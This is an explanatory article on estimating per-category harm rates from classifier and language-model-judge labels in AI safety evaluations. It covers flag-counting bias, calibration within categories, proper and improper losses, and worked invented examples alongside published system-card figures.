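# Estimating harm rates by category from classifier-based AI safety evaluations

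## What a category harm rate is and how classifiers are used to estimate it

A category harm rate is the share of an AI system's responses in one category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, that are truly harmful under a stated rule. Developers and outside evaluators publish these rates to show where a language model is dangerous and whether a new version is safer than the last. An evaluation can include many thousands of responses, more than people can read, so evaluators usually label them with a classifier (a statistical model trained to sort text) or a second language model acting as a judge. The published rate is therefore an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how good the labels are and how the evaluator calculates a percentage from them.

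In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluator gives a set of prompts, each assigned to a category, to the *tested system*, the AI model whose responses are being evaluated. Each response and its prompt form an *item*. A *predictor*, which may be a classifier, a language-model judge or another statistical model, then processes every item. It outputs either a *score*, a number between 0 and 1 meant as a probability of harm, or a *flag*, a yes-or-no verdict. Flags come either from comparing a score with a threshold, such as 0.5, or directly from a judge. The evaluator then summarizes the outputs for each category in a table.

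OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company released with its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, contains a table of this kind. OpenAI assembled conversations that represent difficult examples from real use, ran each model on them, and checked whether the output broke the company's policy for the category. Language models do the checking: in the system card for the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI describes its predictor as a set of LLM-based grading models that apply the relevant policy. The published score is the share of responses that were not unsafe, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share marked unsafe. These are the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family:

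| Category | Published score (not unsafe) | Marked unsafe (1 minus score) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.934 | 6.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| Extremism | 0.962 | 3.8% |
| Hate | 0.982 | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 0.945 | 5.5% |
| Gore | 0.708 | 29.2% |
| Sexual | 0.948 | 5.2% |
| Sexual/minors | 0.973 | 2.7% |

The table has no item counts or margins of error. All seven models' gore scores are multiples of 1/65 after rounding, which suggests that the category holds 65 conversations or some multiple of 65. If it holds 65, the 29.2% represents 19 responses. OpenAI doesn't report the number of conversations, so this count is inferred from the scores.

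### Defining the target

An evaluator has to define the quantity to be estimated before choosing a method. Let y equal 1 for a harmful item and 0 otherwise. The category harm rate is the average of y over the category's items. To apply this definition, the evaluator must still decide which items to include, what rule determines y, and how much weight to give each prompt.

OpenAI runs its benchmark on the model alone, without the product's filters, so the rates describe the model rather than the product. The unit counted also varies within a single document. The standard tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) count only the final response in a conversation, while the tests that use simulated mental-health conversations count every assistant message. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI checks its newest flagship model's actions as well as its words.

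The labelling rule needs equal care, since there is no single standard of safe behaviour. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the standard varies with the field of application, the law and local norms. Even a developer with a written policy can measure something other than violations of that policy. In April, OpenAI reported a "hate" score of 0.868 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. The company traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policy permits. The graders had in effect applied a stricter rule than the written one, so the resulting 13.2% was not a rate of policy violations.

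Category names can also mislead. By July, OpenAI had merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore", a narrow category that excludes violent roleplay and help with violent acts. GPT-5.5's score for "hate" had risen to 1.000, but OpenAI does not say how much of the rise came from the merger, the translation requests or a newer snapshot of the model. It warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare its latest results with scores from outside the table.

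A plain average counts every prompt equally, so the result depends on which prompts are in the set. This is the main reason why the harm rate on a benchmark is not the rate in actual use. OpenAI built its benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On the difficult harassment prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, which means that the graders marked 17.8% of responses unsafe. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns in a sample resembling ordinary traffic would potentially violate the same policy. The first figure is roughly 320 times the second, partly because the benchmark prompts are harder and partly because the denominators differ. The benchmark figure is a share of hard harassment cases, while the traffic figure is a share of all turns on all subjects, few of which involve harassment.

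*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the traffic figure. The evaluator takes de-identified conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI notes in its account of the method that the same measurement on real traffic after release can then test the forecast. Using real conversations brings the test items much closer to actual use, but the evaluator still has to define which conversations the estimate is meant to cover. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sampled only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out conversations with images or other media.

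The resulting forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The sixfold difference from GPT-5.5's 0.056%, or 56 per 100,000, is not evidence of improvement, because OpenAI had since changed its simulation pipeline substantially and says the older estimates are not comparable. When it simulated both models with the new pipeline, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content from each on average, and harassment was not among the categories with a statistically significant change.

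Benchmark rates are still useful because hard or artificial prompts can reveal rare failures that a sample of traffic would miss. OpenAI, in another of its system cards, treats synthetic and production prompt sets as complementary for this reason. But the wording should match what the rate estimates. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of a probability, and they would weight it by how common such prompts are in real conversations before treating it as a measure of exposure.

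### An example with four categories

An invented evaluation makes the remaining ideas easier to follow, because its true rates are known. It has 10,000 responses, all from one tested system:

| Category | Responses | Truly harmful | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Fraud | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| Self-harm advice | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| Weapons assistance | 500 | 5 | 1% |
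| All categories | 10,000 | 685 | 6.85% |

The overall rate of 6.85% differs from the rate in each of the four categories. It is closest to the rates for fraud and harassment because those categories supply 80% of the responses. Weighting the categories equally would give an average of 4.5% for the same system behaviour.

The overall rate can also stay the same while the system becomes much more dangerous. Suppose an update reduces harmful harassment responses from 500 to 450 and raises harmful weapons responses from 5 to 55. The total is still 685 and the overall rate is still 6.85%, but the weapons rate has risen from 1% to 11%.

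Real models also differ across categories. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) graded harmful outputs from 23 models in 15 categories, and one model scored 0.91 on financial scams but 0.47 on dehumanization. These scores measure how harmful the outputs are, not how often harm occurs, so their average is not a harm rate. They still support reporting by category.

### Three ways to get a rate

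The simplest method is to count flags: divide the number of flagged items in a category by the number of items. Its accuracy depends on two properties of the predictor. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful items that the predictor flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. Here is how one imaginary predictor might do on the 5,000 harassment items:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
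|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Truly harmless | 180 | 4,320 | 4,500 |
| Total | 630 | 4,370 | 5,000 |

The sensitivity is 450 out of 500, or 90%, and the specificity 4,320 out of 4,500, or 96%. Both sound respectable. But the predictor flags 630 items, which gives a rate of 12.6% where the truth is 10%, because the 180 false alarms outnumber the 50 misses. In general, the expected share of flags is

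sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse this bias for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The same algebra applies if "correct" is replaced with "harmful". The share of flags is too high on average whenever the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is about 29% for the predictor in the table. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same in every category, counting flags would therefore tend to overstate all four rates.

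An evaluator can instead average the scores without a threshold. This works when the predictor is *calibrated within a category*, which means that among the category's items with a given score, the share that is harmful equals that score. Suppose another predictor gives 1,000 harassment items a score of 0.4, and 400 of them are harmful. It gives the other 4,000 a score of 0.025, and 100 of those are harmful. The average score is 10%, which is the true rate. Counting flags would give 0% with a threshold of 0.5 and 20% with a threshold of 0.3. Calibration has to hold within each category because a predictor that is calibrated over all 10,000 items may still score harassment too low and weapons too high.

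The third method is to fit a statistical model with a term for each category. It requires an *audit sample*: items that the evaluator draws by a known random rule and has people label. (Evaluators also use audit samples to estimate sensitivity and specificity, since in practice nobody knows the true counts for all the items.) A common form of the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x + u,

where p is the probability that an item is harmful, x is something known about the item, such as a classifier's score, and u is an adjustment shared by all items in the category. The evaluator fits a, b and the four values of u to the audit sample, computes p for every item, and averages p within each category.

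Small categories provide few labels. A random audit of 50 of the 500 weapons responses would miss all five harmful ones about 59% of the time, and an estimate from those labels alone would then be zero. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between using each category's labels alone and ignoring the differences between categories. The model estimates each category's rate from its own data and the other categories' data, and relies more on the other categories when a category has little data. The weapons estimate would move towards the other categories' rates, while the harassment estimate would move much less because it is based on more labels.

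### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can compare these methods using two kinds of error. *Item-level error* is the average loss between a predictor's scores and the labels of individual items. With squared loss, an item with score s and label y contributes (s − y)². *Estimation error* is the difference between the estimated and true category harm rates, also squared when using squared loss. The 12.6% estimate for harassment is off by 0.026, so its squared error is about 0.0007. A low item-level error does not ensure a low estimation error.

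Squared loss is a *proper loss*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. For an item with a 10% chance of being harmful, a score of 0.1 has an expected squared loss of 0.09. A score of 0 or 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.10, so moving the score in either direction raises the expected loss.

Even an evaluator who knows a category's true rate exactly will have some item-level error, because labels vary within the category. This *within-group variance* equals the true rate times one minus the true rate, which is 0.09 for harassment and 0.0099 for weapons assistance. A predictor that gave every harassment item a score of 0.10 would have an estimation error of zero for the category rate, but an item-level error of 0.09.

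## Why the best predictor of single responses can give the wrong rate

As the harassment example showed, a predictor can have a sizeable item-level error and still give an exact category rate. An evaluator who picks the predictor with the lowest item-level error can also end up with a worse rate than another predictor would give.

### How squared loss splits

Take a category whose true rate is t, and suppose that a predictor gives every item the same estimate q. Its error on an item with label y is q − y, which equals (q − t) + (t − y). Squaring this gives

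(q − y)² = (q − t)² + 2(q − t)(t − y) + (t − y)².

The expected item-level error is the average of this expression over the category's items. The term (q − t)² is the same for every item, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The product in the middle averages zero, because the labels average t. What remains is (t − y)², which equals (1 − t)² for the harmful items (a share t of the total) and t² for the harmless ones (a share 1 − t). Its average is t(1 − t)² + (1 − t)t², which simplifies to t(1 − t). Therefore

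expected item-level error = (q − t)² + t(1 − t).

Here (q − t)² is the estimation error and t(1 − t) is the within-group variance, which does not depend on q. If predictors could give only one number per category, the number with the lowest item-level error would therefore also be the closest to the true rate.

The problem starts when scores vary from item to item. Write f for an item's score. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applying this to the errors f − y gives

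item-level error = (mean of f − t)² + Var(y − f).

The estimation error is now the squared gap between the average score and the true rate. Var(y − f) measures how much the errors vary between items, and it equals t(1 − t) + Var(f) − 2Cov(y, f). A predictor can therefore bring Var(y − f) below the within-group variance, t(1 − t), by giving harmful items higher scores than harmless ones. When all the scores are equal, Var(f) and the covariance are zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

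When an evaluator averages the scores, the resulting rate depends only on the mean of f, not on Var(y − f). But Var(y − f) can make up most of the item-level error, so a predictor that separates harmful from harmless items well can have the lowest item-level error even if its scores are too high on average.

Item-level error does set a limit on how wrong the rate can be. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimation error is never larger than the item-level error, and the gap between the average score and the true rate is at most the square root of the item-level error. An item-level error of 0.0027, for instance, guarantees a rate within about 5.2 percentage points of the truth. That is useful for a category with a true rate of 40%, but at 2% it allows any estimate from 0 to 7.2%. (All of this holds for squared loss; log loss and other losses divide differently.)

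### Two predictors for self-harm advice

The self-harm category in the invented evaluation has 1,500 responses, of which 30 are harmful, a true rate of 2%. Predictor P scores each harmful response 0.70 and each harmless one 0.03. Predictor Q scores every response 0.02.

| | Predictor P | Predictor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (estimated rate) | 4.34% | 2.00% |
| Item-level error | 0.00268 | 0.01960 |
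| Estimation error, (mean of f − t)² | 0.00055 | 0 |
| Variance of the errors, Var(y − f) | 0.00213 | 0.01960 |

P's squared error is 0.09 on a harmful response and 0.0009 on a harmless one. Weighting these by 2% and 98% gives 0.0027, about one seventh of Q's item-level error. P also ranks every harmful response above every harmless one, which Q cannot do. But estimating the number of harmful responses from P's average score gives 65 when there are 30, while Q's average score gives exactly 30.

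The comparison is too favorable to Q, which is exact only because its constant was set using the true rate. Even so, Q would give a better rate than P with any constant between 0 and 4.3%. Its more serious weakness is that its estimate stays the same when the tested system changes. If an update raised the true rate to 10%, Q would still give 2%, whereas P's average would rise to 9.7%.

P's scores are too high on average, even though it gives 0.03 to every harmless response and 0.70 to every harmful one. Counting the responses that score above 0.5 would give exactly 2%, although few real predictors separate the two groups so cleanly. Subtracting 0.0234 from every score would also make the rate exact, and would lower P's item-level error from 0.00268 to 0.00213. Removing the average error always improves both the rate and the item-level error. The two goals conflict when an evaluator has to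 choose among a few ready-made predictors without knowing the average error of each, which human labels can supply.

The size of P's average error also depends on the category. Suppose P gives the same two scores in all four categories of the invented evaluation. Its average score is then 0.03 + 0.67t:

| Category | True rate | P's average score | Gap (points) | P's item-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
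| Harassment | 10% | 9.70% | −0.30 | 0.0098 |
| Fraud | 5% | 6.35% | +1.35 | 0.0054 |
| Self-harm advice | 2% | 4.34% | +2.34 | 0.0027 |
| Weapons assistance | 1% | 3.67% | +2.67 | 0.0018 |

Item-level error falls from the top row to the bottom, while the error in the rate grows. An evaluator who looked only at item-level error would trust P most on weapons assistance, where its estimate is nearly four times the true rate. The estimates are also closer together than the true rates. The true rate of harassment is ten times that of weapons assistance, but P's estimate for harassment is less than three times its estimate for weapons assistance.

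### Which errors cancel

P scores the 30 harmful self-harm responses too low by 0.30 each, a total of 9. It scores the 1,470 harmless ones too high by 0.03 each, a total of 44.1. These errors partly cancel, leaving an excess of 35.1. Dividing that by 1,500 responses gives the 2.34-point gap between the estimated rate and the true rate. The estimated rate is correct only when the overestimates and underestimates have equal totals.

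To see what a larger evaluation would change, write the error on each item as c + r, where c is a part that all the items share and r varies around zero. If the r values are independent and have standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the average over n items is

c² + s²/n.

With s = 0.2, the independent part typically contributes about 0.5 percentage points of error to a rate from 1,500 items and about 0.05 points to a rate from 150,000. A shared error of c = 0.02 contributes two points in both cases, because it does not depend on n.

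Scoring more responses can make a results table more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong rate. If an evaluator treated P's scores as true measurements, the usual 95% interval for self-harm would run from about 3.9% to 4.8%. With a hundred times as many responses, it would run from roughly 4.3% to 4.4%.

*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), a review of statistical analysis with predicted data, argues that the systematic errors of body mass index need not vanish with aggregation. Some public health researchers defend the index as a measure of obesity in whole populations because they believe errors on individuals average out, a belief also common outside AI safety. The review compares the index with body-scan measurements of fat in a national US health survey. The two measures correlated strongly, but they disagreed about who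 was obese for a considerable share of people, and the disagreement differed between men and women.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and concluded that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for k equally correlated judges, k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.21), gives the same figure. The formula's result never exceeds 1/0.21, or about 4.8, so even a thousand such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Repeated votes from a single model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a test set for judges. Agreement between judges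 is therefore weak evidence that a rate is right.

### The same problem with flags

A flag is a score of 0 or 1, so its squared error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The item-level error is therefore the share of items the predictor gets wrong, counting false alarms and misses together. The size of the error in the rate depends on the absolute difference between the number of false alarms and the number of misses. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) makes the same general distinction between accuracy on single items and accuracy on the share.

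Here are four imaginary judges on the 1,500 self-harm responses, of which 30 are harmful:

| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Responses flagged | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 98.0% | 30 | 2.0% |
| B | 0 | 30 | 98.0% | 60 | 4.0% |
| C | 30 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0% |
| D | 2 | 20 | 98.5% | 48 | 3.2% |

Judges A, B and C are equally accurate, but their estimates range from zero to twice the true rate. Judge D is the most accurate of the four, yet it overstates the rate by more than half. Judge B's item-level error is 0.02, and only 0.0004 of that is estimation error. Doubling the estimate of a category's harm rate therefore has almost no effect on the measure most people would use to choose a judge.

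Judge C flags nothing, and it scores well only because harm is rare. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which proposes a new way to detect successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with forbidden requests), reports average absolute error against human labels. Because that measure rewards a classifier that rarely flags, the paper also reports F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that the classifier finds. Judge C would score zero on F1. But F1 would not pick out the judge that gives the right rate here, since that is Judge A, whose F1 of 0.50 is lower than Judge D's 0.72.

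Judge A's estimate would also become wrong if the true rate changed. The judge finds half of the harmful responses and wrongly flags about 1% of the harmless ones. If an update doubled the number of harmful responses to 60 and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 45 responses, giving a rate of 3% instead of 4%. As with the harassment predictor earlier, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at only one true rate, so a judge that gives the exact rate in one harm category will usually be wrong in categories with other rates.

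### Two studies with known group averages

Two recent studies compare predictions for individuals with averages for groups. Neither is about AI harm, so applying their results to safety evaluation is an inference based on the shared mathematics.

Salerno and colleagues ran a simulation-based case study of turnout by race in the 2008 US general election. They used voter records from Florida, where voters report their own race when they register, so the true turnout of each group is known. To estimate turnout as if it were unknown, they assigned each voter the most probable race for their surname, according to a census list, and calculated turnout for each predicted group. The table below gives their results, with gaps in percentage points. AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

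| Group | Accuracy | AUC | True turnout | Estimated turnout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.1% | 0.83 | 74.9% | 73.9% | −0.96 |
| Black | 88.1% | 0.85 | 71.6% | 71.5% | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 94.2% | 0.93 | 62.8% | 63.4% | +0.54 |
| Asian | 98.5% | 0.85 | 61.0% | 60.7% | −0.31 |
| Other | 96.1% | 0.52 | 63.8% | 62.1% | −1.71 |

The error in turnout is largest for the "Other" group, although the predictor is 96% accurate there, and smallest for Black voters, for whom it is only 88% accurate. This is partly because accuracy is a poor measure for small groups. The AUC for "Other" is 0.52, which means that surnames give almost no information about who belongs to the group. The 96% accuracy hides this, much as Judge C's 98% doesn't show whether it can find harm. An analyst could have used AUC to spot the problem with "Other", but not to rank the groups by error, since Hispanic voters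 have the highest AUC and only the third-smallest error.

The errors are less than two points on rates above 60%. The study also differs from most safety evaluations because Salerno and colleagues knew who had voted and predicted each person's group. The closest equivalent would be a classifier that sorts responses into the wrong harm categories when the harm labels are correct.

In a smaller simulation in the same review, Salerno and colleagues generated an outcome as the sum of ten independent variables plus noise, with each variable having the same effect. A model trained on nine of the variables predicted the outcome well, but when they used its predictions to estimate the effect of the missing variable, the estimate was close to zero. By analogy, a harm predictor that ignores something specific to one category could do well on most responses and still understate the difference between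 that category and the rest.

Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, studied models that predict how much an intervention, such as a special offer, changes each person's behaviour. They first simulated two groups, of 150 and 100 people, with known individual effects. They built a predictor by adding noise and a different shift for each group to the true effects, choosing the shifts so that the errors cancelled over the whole population. The predictor was unbiased overall but biased upward in one group and downward in the other. Larger samples gave more precise estimates of these two biases but did not change the biases themselves.

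This predictor was designed to have the fault, so it proves only that the pattern is possible. Persson and colleagues therefore trained several widely used machine-learning methods on the simulated data. The trained models also had group biases, even though group membership was among their inputs, and the sign and size of the bias varied from model to model. The researchers attribute this to the models minimizing error over all the data, which does not make errors cancel within each group when groups differ in size and in how noisy their data are.

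The study also includes a real experiment at Booking.com, which randomly showed or withheld a free benefit, with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. Persson and colleagues averaged an existing model's predicted effects by country and compared them with the effects measured in the experiment. The predicted effects covered a much narrower range than the measured ones, as P's estimates do across the four harm categories. The five largest countries supplied over 75% of the data, and their estimated biases were all within one standard deviation of zero, using the standard deviation of the measured country effects. Among the smallest countries, the biases ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Some of that spread is probably sampling noise, since the measured effects are less certain in small countries, although the company had excluded countries with fewer than 10,000 sessions.

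A pooled harm predictor could fail in the same way. In the invented evaluation, 500 of the 10,000 responses concern weapons assistance. Suppose a predictor's average score equals the true harm rate in every category, and someone then adds 0.05 to each weapons score. The estimated weapons rate rises from 1% to 6%, but the item-level error over all 10,000 responses rises by only 0.000125. Lowering the harassment scores by 0.005 on average would make the overall rate exact again, so checking that rate would not reveal the error in the weapons estimate. Survey researchers have seen similar divergences when choosing models by individual-level error.

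### Evidence from safety evaluations

The direct test would be to rank several harm predictors by their error on single responses, rank them again by the error in their estimated rate for each harm category, and compare the two rankings. No published safety evaluation appears to include this test, but some include similar ones.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compares nine automated evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 responses. It reports both the average absolute error on single responses and the average signed error, which is how far the evaluator's mean score is too high or too low. Ranking the evaluators by absolute error gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the size of the signed error. StrongREJECT's rubric-based evaluator comes first on both, with 0.077 and +0.012, and a simple search for refusal phrases comes last, with 0.580 and +0.484.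 Only two pairs of neighbours change places, and the differences within each pair are within the margins of error. In one of these pairs, OpenAI's moderation tool and the PAIR evaluator have similar absolute errors (0.197 and 0.205), but the moderation tool scores responses 0.161 too low on average and PAIR scores them 0.152 too high. Replacing one with the other would therefore greatly change the reported level of harm.

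A newer comparison by Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gives a similar result. One of its test sets has 330 responses, of which human labellers judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks, a rate of 22.1%. Mu reports percentages precise enough to recover the counts for three of the evaluators. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, has 6 misses and 10 false alarms, so counting the responses it flags gives a rate of 23.3%. StrongREJECT has 8 and 15, which gives 24.2%, and JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single verdict, has 18 and 30, which gives 25.8%. The most accurate of the three therefore also gives the rate closest to the human labellers'. JailbreakBench gets 48 responses wrong, but its count is only 12 too high because its 18 misses offset 18 of its false alarms.

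These results suggest that item-level error is a reasonable way to reject poor predictors. They give less support for using it to choose between good predictors, whose average errors are small and similar. The results also pool all the harm categories, so biases of opposite sign in different categories could cancel out and go unnoticed.

Some evidence suggests that rankings built on averages can be wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work by Gera and colleagues, who tested 48 versions of language-model judges and found that a judge that is better at single verdicts is not necessarily better at ranking whole systems. In safety testing, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how a ranking of jailbreak methods reversed. Its example is Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.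 The judge therefore has thousands of chances to flag a harmless response by mistake, and every such mistake raises the measured success rate. On one small model, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers accounted for the share of flags that were false.

The same study found that safety judges are more accurate for some kinds of harm than others, so their biases are unlikely to be equal across categories. However, its human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged. This sample is unusually hard and leaves out the harmful responses that judge missed, so the labels cannot be used to measure how far each category's estimated rate was from the true rate.

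## How the choice of loss changes the answer

The calculations so far used squared loss. Developers train most classifiers with log loss, and papers about safety judges often report absolute error, accuracy or AUC. Evaluators who compare the same predictors by different measures may choose different predictors, and so publish different category rates.

### The general split

Suppose that a predictor gives every item in a category the same estimate q, and that the true rate is t. Under squared loss, the expected loss is (q − t)² plus the within-group variance. Every proper loss divides in the same way:

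expected loss = H(t) + d(t, q).

H(t) is the *entropy*, the expected loss of an estimate that equals the true rate. It depends only on t, so no choice of q can reduce it. The other term, d(t, q), is the *divergence*, the extra loss from stating q when the rate is t. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines it as the expected loss of q minus the entropy. A proper loss has its lowest expected value at the true rate, so the divergence cannot be negative. For squared loss and log loss, it is zero only when q = t.

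Log loss is −ln q for a harmful item and −ln(1 − q) for a harmless one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its two parts are

H(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t)

d(t, q) = t ln(t / q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t) / (1 − q)).

Expected log loss is the sum of the Shannon entropy of the true rate t and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between t and the estimate q. For small errors, the divergence is close to (q − t)² / (2t(1 − t)). The denominator shrinks as t approaches 0 or 1, so the same error adds more to log loss in a rare category. An estimate that is one percentage point too high adds 0.0001 to squared loss at any true rate. It adds about 0.0002 to log loss when the true rate is 40%, but 0.0019 when the true rate is 2%.

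Raw losses are not comparable across categories because the entropy differs between them. In the invented evaluation, predicting the correct rate would give a log loss of 0.325 for harassment and 0.056 for weapons assistance. Predicting twice the correct rate for weapons assistance would raise its loss only to 0.059. Comparing two predictors on the same items avoids the problem because both losses then contain the same entropy.

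When scores vary from item to item, a predictor can bring its loss below H(t) by separating harmful from harmless items. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits the loss in this case into three parts. *Calibration loss* comes from differences between a score and the share of positives among items with that score. *Grouping loss* arises when items with the same score have different chances of being positive, and *irreducible loss* comes from the randomness of single labels. Within one category, only calibration loss can make the average score wrong.

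Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of the group have it. The classifier is calibrated for the group as a whole, but the share with cancer could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. If those subgroups were two harm categories, the evaluator would report 60% for both. Calibration therefore has to hold within each category, and the risk of error is greatest in small ones. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) shows that the error in a subgroup's average is at most the predictor's average absolute error over all items, measured against their true probabilities, divided by the subgroup's share of the items. Weapons assistance makes up 5% of the invented evaluation, so an average error of half a percentage point over all items would allow its rate to be wrong by up to 10 points.

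### Squared loss and log loss at a rate of 2%

The next table gives the divergence for four estimates of a category whose true rate is 2%.

| Estimate | Extra squared loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0004 | 0.0063 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.0411 |
| 0% | 0.0004 | infinite |

Under squared loss, 4% is as bad as zero and slightly worse than 0.1%. Under log loss, it is far better than either. Doubling the true rate costs four times as much as halving it under squared loss, but only 1.6 times as much under log loss. (The small-error formula would give 0.0102 for the 4% estimate and 0.0026 for the 1% estimate, so it is only a rough guide when errors are this large.)

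Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of loss should depend on the application. More labels would therefore not settle the disagreement about 4% and 0.1%.

An estimate of zero has infinite log loss as soon as one harmful item appears. Software often avoids this by replacing scores of zero with a small positive minimum, but the choice of minimum then affects the results. A harmful item that scored zero adds 6.9 to the total loss if the minimum is 0.001, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. Evaluators who report log loss should state the minimum they used.

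Extreme scores can also make log loss a poor guide to the harm rate. In a case adapted from Li and colleagues, every item has a 50% chance of being harmful. One predictor scores 90% of the items 0.5 and the rest 0.000045, so its average is 45%, which is off by 5 points. Another scores every item 0.75, which is off by 25 points. Compared with scoring every item 0.5, the first predictor's extra log loss is 0.43 and the second's is 0.14, so an evaluator using log loss would choose the second, less accurate estimate of the rate. The extra squared loss is 0.025 for the first and 0.0625 for the second, so an evaluator using squared loss would make the better choice here.

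In another of their constructions, the predictor with the lower loss gives the worse rate estimate. Suppose a category has no harmful items. One predictor scores 1% of the items 1 and the rest 0, while a second scores every item 0.05. The first has the higher squared loss, 0.01 against 0.0025, but its estimated rate of 1% is closer to the true rate of zero than the second's 5%. A proper loss ensures that the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss, but if two predictors are both flawed, the one with the lower loss may still give the worse rate estimate.

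### Measures that favour a wrong rate

Absolute error, the distance |y − q| between an estimate and a label, is not proper. A harmful item contributes 1 − q and a harmless one contributes q, so the expected value is

t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q = t + q(1 − 2t).

When the true rate t is below one half, the expected absolute error rises with the estimate q, so an estimate of zero minimizes it. At a true rate of 2%, the correct estimate has an expected absolute error of 0.0392, almost twice the 0.02 for an estimate of zero. Li and colleagues explain that expected absolute error is minimized by the median, which is zero when most items are harmless, while a rate is a mean.

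The problem arises only when an evaluator compares estimates with individual labels. The absolute difference between the estimated and true rates is a sound measure of error in a category rate, because it is lowest when the two rates are equal.

Accuracy has a similar fault. If no item has more than a 50% chance of being harmful, flagging nothing maximizes expected accuracy. With a flagging threshold below 0.5, a predictor that gives true probabilities can be less accurate than one that gives false ones. Take 100 responses, each with a 20% chance of being harmful, and a threshold of 0.1. A predictor that gives the true probability flags all 100 and is right about 20 times. One that scores them all 0.05 flags none and is right about 80 times.

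In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures for models that predict medical outcomes. They classified accuracy, F1 and the other measures based on flags as improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the true rate. They also asked whether each measure has a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance or weighing the consequences of mistakes. F1 was the only measure that failed both tests.

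AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC is 0.91 and would stay the same if every probability were divided by 100. Likewise, predictor P has an AUC of 1 for self-harm advice. Dividing its scores by 100 would leave the AUC at 1 but change the estimated rate from 4.34% to 0.04%. An evaluator can use AUC to check whether a predictor separates harmful from harmless responses, but not whether its average score is right.

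### What ordinary training does to category rates

The loss used in training also affects the estimated rates. The logistic regression from the first section, log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x + u, where u is a term for each category, reproduces the category rates of its training data exactly if it is fitted by minimizing log loss without a penalty.

The reason lies in how log loss responds to a small change in an item's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The loss changes at a rate of p − y, the gap between the fitted probability and the label. A category's term u enters the log-odds of every item in that category and of no others. Changing u therefore changes the total loss at a rate equal to the sum of p − y over the category. At the minimum this sum is zero, so

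sum of p over the category's training items = number of harmful items among them.

Dividing both sides by the number of items gives the category rate. The result holds even if x is useless or the model fits individual items poorly, but only for the training items. If 3% of a category's audit sample happens to be harmful when the true rate is 2%, the model reproduces the 3%. If the sample contains no harmful items, the fit pushes u towards minus infinity and the fitted rate towards zero.

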